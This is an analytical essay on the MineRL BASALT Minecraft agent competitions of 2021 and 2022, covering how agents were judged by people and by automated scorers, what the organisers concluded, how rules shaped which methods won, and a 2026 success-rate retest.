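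A neural network determined whether each episode in these tests was a success. It classified each frame as cave or not, and the agent had to stay in a cave for 100 frames in a row. The network classified 97.89% of the frames in its validation set correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would get 100 cave frames in a row right only 12% of the time, but neighbouring frames look alike, so the mistakes probably cluster and the test is less strict than this. Malato and colleagues also looked at unusual episodes themselves, such as ones in which the agent dug its own cave or walked through somewhere very dark.

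Automatic scoring was harder on two other open-ended tasks, finding an ocean and digging a hole. The agents' attempts were scored with MineCLIP, a model that measures how well a video matches a written description. On the ocean task, all five agents averaged between 19.82 and 20.47, with standard deviations of about 1. One of them, GAIL, failed all four of the study's tasks with a clear success condition. Either GAIL was unusually good at finding oceans, or MineCLIP could not tell good attempts from bad ones. A scorer like this could not replace human judges in measuring the gap between agents and human players.

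Most other Minecraft research has used different tests. According to *MCU* (2023), which proposes a broader evaluation framework, there is no unified benchmark, and researchers test each agent on its own set of tasks. Even if a newer agent builds impressive houses in one of these tests, it cannot be placed on the BASALT scale unless judges compare it with the same people and agents used in BASALT.

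We also can't estimate the gap from progress at mining diamonds. One version of VPT obtained diamonds in 20% of its attempts, according to the 2022 retrospective. People take much longer to find diamonds than to pen two cows, yet the organisers' fine-tuned VPT agent scored -0.19 on the pen task, more than 2.6 points below both expert players. The diamond-mining version learned from a reward function, so better results with diamonds may only reflect better learning from rewards.

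Judging a new agent in the same way would not be very expensive, because *BEDD* includes the recordings of all 17 entries, the test worlds and the software for the judging website. The average entry took part in about 360 matches. At the 3.75 dollars that the organisers paid per answer, judging a new agent as thoroughly would cost about 1,350 dollars before fees and take around 30 hours of the judges' time. The 2022 scores show how far that year's agents were behind two people, but we can't tell from them how a current agent would do.

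## What the organisers concluded

The organisers wrote a retrospective after each competition. In both, they concluded that the competition had met its main goals and listed things they would change. The results support some of their conclusions better than others.

### The judgements of 2021

Shah and colleagues were pleased that each of the top three teams did well on a different task, which they took as a sign that the tasks make different demands. The evidence for this is strongest on MakeWaterfall, where KAIROS led the next team by 2.6 points. Obsidian's 0.27-point lead over mina on FindCave and NotYourRL's 0.59-point lead over obsidian on the animal pen are less certain, because both are smaller than the typical uncertainty of a single rating, 0.7. The pattern mostly disappeared in 2022, when GoUp came first on three of the four tasks.

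The organisers had meant FindCave to be the easy task, but they wrote that even the best agents found caves far less often than people did. They gave no success rates, but KAIROS's own study and the results of the two expert players in 2022 both support their conclusion.

They also concluded that teams had made little progress on the house, since all the submissions received similar scores. Similar scores alone don't show this, because eleven good submissions could also have scored alike. Better evidence comes from obsidian's unfinished houses and from KAIROS's study, in which people were 15 points ahead of the winning agent. A year later, agents trailed people more on the animal pen than on the house, so a task's difficulty for people turned out to be a poor guide to its difficulty for agents.

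Shah and colleagues say that human judging let them keep the rules relaxed. Participants asked very few questions about what the rules allowed, unlike in other competitions. Human judging also made the ranking so noisy that a second evaluation might have reordered the top three. The relaxed rules let a partly scripted agent win, which became the organisers' main worry after the second competition.

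### Why few teams took part in 2021

BASALT received 271 submissions in 2021, while its sister competition, MineRL Diamond, received 1,190. Shah and colleagues suspect four causes:

1. The submission system was difficult to use, partly because each team had to submit agents for four tasks.
2. Without a reward function, a team could hardly tell whether a change had improved its agent.
3. The public leaderboard rested on too few comparisons and had a completely different order from the final one.
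4. Even FindCave was too hard for quick experiments.

The second and third causes made each other worse. Teams had to judge their agents by eye, and the leaderboard was mostly noise, so it was little help in checking those judgements. Understandably, only about five teams tried a method of their own instead of adjusting the baseline.

But the comparison with Diamond makes the problem look worse than it was. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) credits much of that year's activity to a new introductory track with few restrictions. Before this track existed, Diamond received 662 submissions in 2019 and 490 in 2020. BASALT, in its first year, had roughly half as many submissions as Diamond had in those years, rather than the quarter suggested by Diamond's 2021 total.

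### Which recommendations the organisers followed

Shah and colleagues recommended that future competitions allow at least three months for judging, make the public leaderboard accurate or remove it, and make participation easier, for example with more baselines, better tutorials and simpler installation.

The organisers did the most to address the last of these. In the introductory track of 2022, Milani and colleagues rewarded agents for each step towards a diamond shovel and counted only the best of 20 episodes. One version of VPT finds diamonds in 20% of episodes, so it would have about a 99% chance of finding them at least once in 20 episodes. A newcomer could therefore complete most of the steps with an existing model. The track taught people to use the software, but it gave them no practice with human feedback, and the four main tasks still had no score.

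The VPT baseline was a much better starting point than the 2021 baseline, but teams still had no working example that used any feedback other than demonstrations.

In 2021 the organisers announced the winners about a week before the workshop. In 2022 they did not finish judging in time for the conference. They presented only preliminary results at the workshop, according to NeurIPS's *Competition results and highlights*, and kept collecting judgements until January 2023. They kept the public leaderboard, but the paid judges started work only after the submission deadline. Milani and colleagues do not report how well the public leaderboard matched the final ranking.

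One of the biggest changes was the move from contractors to online judges. Milani and colleagues found that the judges' written explanations helped substantially to filter out careless answers, and they recommend the same arrangement to other competitions.

The judging cost 14,849 dollars, or about 4.87 dollars per valid comparison. The organisers had expected each answer to take 15 minutes and set the payment to match, but workers needed only about five, so they earned almost 44 dollars an hour instead of the intended 15. With a better estimate, the same money could have bought nearly three times as many comparisons, though perhaps less careful ones.

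More teams entered in 2022, and Milani and colleagues also see growing interest on the project's chat server. But by their own count, messages there fell from 7,047 in 2021 to 5,800 in 2022, and new users from 955 to 731. The decline is weak evidence about interest in BASALT, because Diamond shared the server in 2021 and attracted most of that year's newcomers.

### Intent and ranking

Milani and colleagues think that in most competitions of this kind, a team can rank well while ignoring what the organisers hoped to encourage. The BASALT organisers wanted teams to teach agents through human feedback, but the judges saw only videos. A scripted agent would therefore get the same rating as an agent that had learned from people if both built equally good houses.

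This resembles the boat race that the organisers had used to explain the dangers of reward functions. They cared about how agents learned but gave prizes for how well agents did the tasks, so teams sensibly focused on performance. Human judges, unlike a program, could assess whether an agent had done the task well, but they had no way of assessing how it had learned to do it.

The organisers' example is KAIROS, which gave up its winning scripts for human preferences in 2022 and finished slightly below the baseline.

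To reward such attempts, the organisers let each of their five advisers award a research prize of 1,000 dollars. The advisers read a description of each method, watched a video of the agent and could look up its score. They chose independently. Three picked teams that had tried to learn from human comparisons, with two choosing KABasalt and one choosing KAIROS. The other two picked UniTeam, which copied recorded play and had already won 4,000 dollars for second place.

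The research prizes did little to offset the incentive to rank highly. First place was worth 7,000 dollars, so even a team that won over all five advisers would have earned less than GoUp. The prizes also rewarded promising ideas whether or not they worked. An adviser cannot tell from a description and a video whether human comparisons improved an agent.

For future competitions, Milani and colleagues recommend a diverse set of baselines, so that teams can see what the organisers are looking for and have working code to build on. This largely repeats the 2021 recommendation. Both years support it, because most of the 2021 teams built on whatever code they received, and a working preference baseline would have saved KABasalt much of its software work in 2022. Yet the training example the organisers released in 2023 was again behavioural cloning.

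More baselines would probably lead more teams to try human feedback, but they would not stop a scripted agent from winning.

### What stricter rules would have done

The organisers could also have restricted the methods, as they did in MineRL Diamond. Milani and colleagues say the drawback is that somebody has to check every entry and keep explaining what the rules allow. After the first Diamond competition in 2019, the organisers already planned to clarify the rules to attract more participants, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

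By 2021, Diamond's research track prohibited hand-written behaviour, extra rewards, removing actions by hand, and choosing between sub-policies based on what the agent observed. As Kanervisto and colleagues explain, the organisers also scrambled the observations and actions so that people could not read them, which made it hard to write rules about them. The organisers inspected the code in both rounds and retrained the finalists' agents with at most eight million steps of play, or about 111 hours. Even so, they had to disqualify the original winner of the 2020 competition afterwards.

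Two teams did well in both the research track and the introductory track, where almost anything was allowed. X3 scored 442 in the introductory track with a hand-written program that used a trained network only to chop trees. In the research track it scored 77, less than the 99 points an agent gets for collecting every item up to a stone pickaxe. WinOrGoHome's score fell from 646 to 23. Some of that drop is due to computing, since its introductory agent trained for about 300 times as many steps as the research track allowed. But the agent's designers had also picked 20 useful actions by hand and added extra rewards.

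Similar rules would have kept KAIROS's 2021 agent and GoUp's agent out of BASALT, because both used a state machine to choose between sub-policies according to what the agent observed. They would probably have excluded the other leading agents of 2021 too, because NotYourRL had removed sneaking and sprinting by hand and obsidian had chosen which items its agent could use in each task. In 2022, scrambled controls would have stopped teams from using VPT directly, since it outputs ordinary keypresses and mouse movements.

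Kanervisto and colleagues recommend running both a strict track and an open one, with larger prizes for the strict one. BASALT could have done this with its four main tasks. GoUp would have won the open track, and agents that had learned from people would have competed with one another in the strict one. A separate ranking would have rewarded the learning methods that worked best, which the research prize did not do.

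### Whether the competitions met their goals

Shah and colleagues call the 2021 competition a success because participants found several different solutions that significantly improved on the baseline. Three teams beat it by a wide margin. The organisers count imitation as a form of learning from human feedback, so obsidian and NotYourRL did what the competition asked, and KAIROS partly did. But none of the top teams used the live human feedback available to them.

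The 2022 competition had a narrower aim, which was for teams to fine-tune a pretrained model using human feedback. Of the top three teams, only GoUp fine-tuned VPT, and only to move its agent around. The two teams that set out to train VPT with human preferences finished below the baseline.

Milani and colleagues claim only that the competition encouraged the development of algorithms for hard-to-specify tasks. The claim is fair, since KAIROS devised a new algorithm, KABasalt published code that connects VPT to standard libraries, and UniTeam later studied its search method in two more papers. It is also a weak claim, because almost any competition with prizes will encourage some development. The results do not support the stronger claim that human feedback other than demonstrations and image labels made agents better at these tasks.

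### Automated judging

In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues propose adding automated judging to the benchmark. They hope researchers will use the 3,049 human comparisons to train models that predict which of two players a person would prefer. Such models would give teams the quick feedback they lacked in 2021. The organisers' guidelines still require human judges for the final evaluation.

Such a model would essentially be a reward model, and it could fail in the same way as NotYourRL's. The two expert players outranked every agent, so a network could predict many of their wins just by recognising human-looking play. It would then overrate a new agent that moved like a person but built nothing. Researchers could check for this by leaving some players out of the training data and testing the model on their matches.

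Some later projects instead use general vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Creative Agents* (2023), GPT-4V receives a written instruction and two Minecraft buildings and picks the better one. The researchers turn its choices into Elo ratings and also have people judge the buildings as a check. They say they use a model partly because human judgements may depend on personal preferences. That reason is a poor fit for BASALT, because people's idea of a beautiful waterfall is part of what the organisers want to measure. A judge that sees only the finished building also cannot tell whether the agent damaged the village while building it.

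The version of *MCU* presented at a 2025 conference includes a judge that works from video. GPT-4o first writes criteria for the task under six headings, such as progress, use of materials and creativity. A program then takes every thirtieth frame of the video, or one image every 1.5 seconds at twenty frames a second. GPT-4o looks for evidence in these images and gives a score between 0 and 1 under each heading. The program compares two attempts by their scores.

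The researchers compared this judge's choices with those of 20 experienced Minecraft players, using 236 pairs of videos for which a player had picked a winner. They measured agreement by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses.

| Judge | Building tasks | Average of five kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 45.0 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 84.0 |

MineCLIP is the older model that gave five agents nearly equal scores for finding an ocean. The researchers also report 91.5% agreement with people, averaged over the six headings, but agreement was only 84.0% for progress on the task, the heading closest to the question BASALT's judges answered.

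GPT-4o's progress scores for single videos had a correlation of 0.78 with people's scores, compared with 0.83 between two people. For creativity, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.69. The model's scores therefore matched people's almost as closely as people's scores matched each other, and using the model cost about one-eighth as much.

These results are promising, but they may not carry over to BASALT. The researchers left out pairs that the players had called a tie or equally bad, but 37% of the answers in BASALT 2022 were draws. The test therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4o would pick a winner in pairs that people call a draw.

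GPT-4o's scores for poor attempts also look doubtful. On the task of building a waterfall, the two VPT agents scored 0.20 and 0.25, while GROOT and STEVE-1 scored 0.15 and 0.05. GROOT and STEVE-1 had instructions for the task, but the VPT agents take none, so nothing directed them to build one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might judge better. The BASALT comparisons would be a good way to test that.

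Another approach is to choose tasks that a program can check. *MineNPC-Task* (2026) uses simple programs to check whether an agent passed or failed, and its developers plan to add partial credit and measures such as time and distance. Automatic checking makes results easy to reproduce, but it brings back the problem that led the BASALT organisers to use human judges.

### A retest in 2026

Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, have since measured the gap between agents and people again, using success rates instead of comparisons. Their agent, Mirror, uses a video model to generate the next few frames as a skilled player would see them, and a second network to predict which action would lead from the current view to the planned one.

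VPT's inverse dynamics model did a similar job to Mirror's second network, but it was trained on recordings by paid players, whereas Mirror's network can learn from the agent's own play. A step is a valid training example even when the action does not have the planned effect, because the program has a record of both the action and its result. The video model was trained on nearly 3,000 hours of Minecraft video and then on the BASALT recordings, and the second network on five hours of play.

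| Task | Mirror | Mirror with recorded actions | UniTeam | Fine-tuned VPT | GoUp | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 91% | 64% | 27% | 36% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| AnimalPen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

All the agents' percentages are multiples of one eleventh, so each agent probably made one attempt in each of the eleven worlds that *BEDD* lists for each task. If so, Mirror found a cave in nine attempts and UniTeam in seven, a difference that could easily be luck. Fine-tuned VPT found one in three attempts, so Mirror's lead over it is much more convincing. Even zero successes in eleven attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24%.

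Ryu and colleagues write that Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered knowledge of the tasks. Their figures support this only for FindCave and MakeWaterfall, and for MakeWaterfall only by a single success when Mirror also learns from recorded actions. GoUp's scripts do far better on the house task and average 45% over the four tasks, compared with 30% and 34% for the two versions of Mirror. Four newer Minecraft agents that follow instructions found caves in 36% to 45% of attempts and failed every attempt at the other tasks. By 2026, a learned agent had come close to people on the task the organisers had meant to be easiest, but no learned agent had completed a pen or a house in this test.

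The success rates also show that pass-or-fail scoring can miss differences in quality. GoUp's 91% on the house task is close to the 100% for people, but the judges in 2022 had rated its houses more than a point below those of both expert players.
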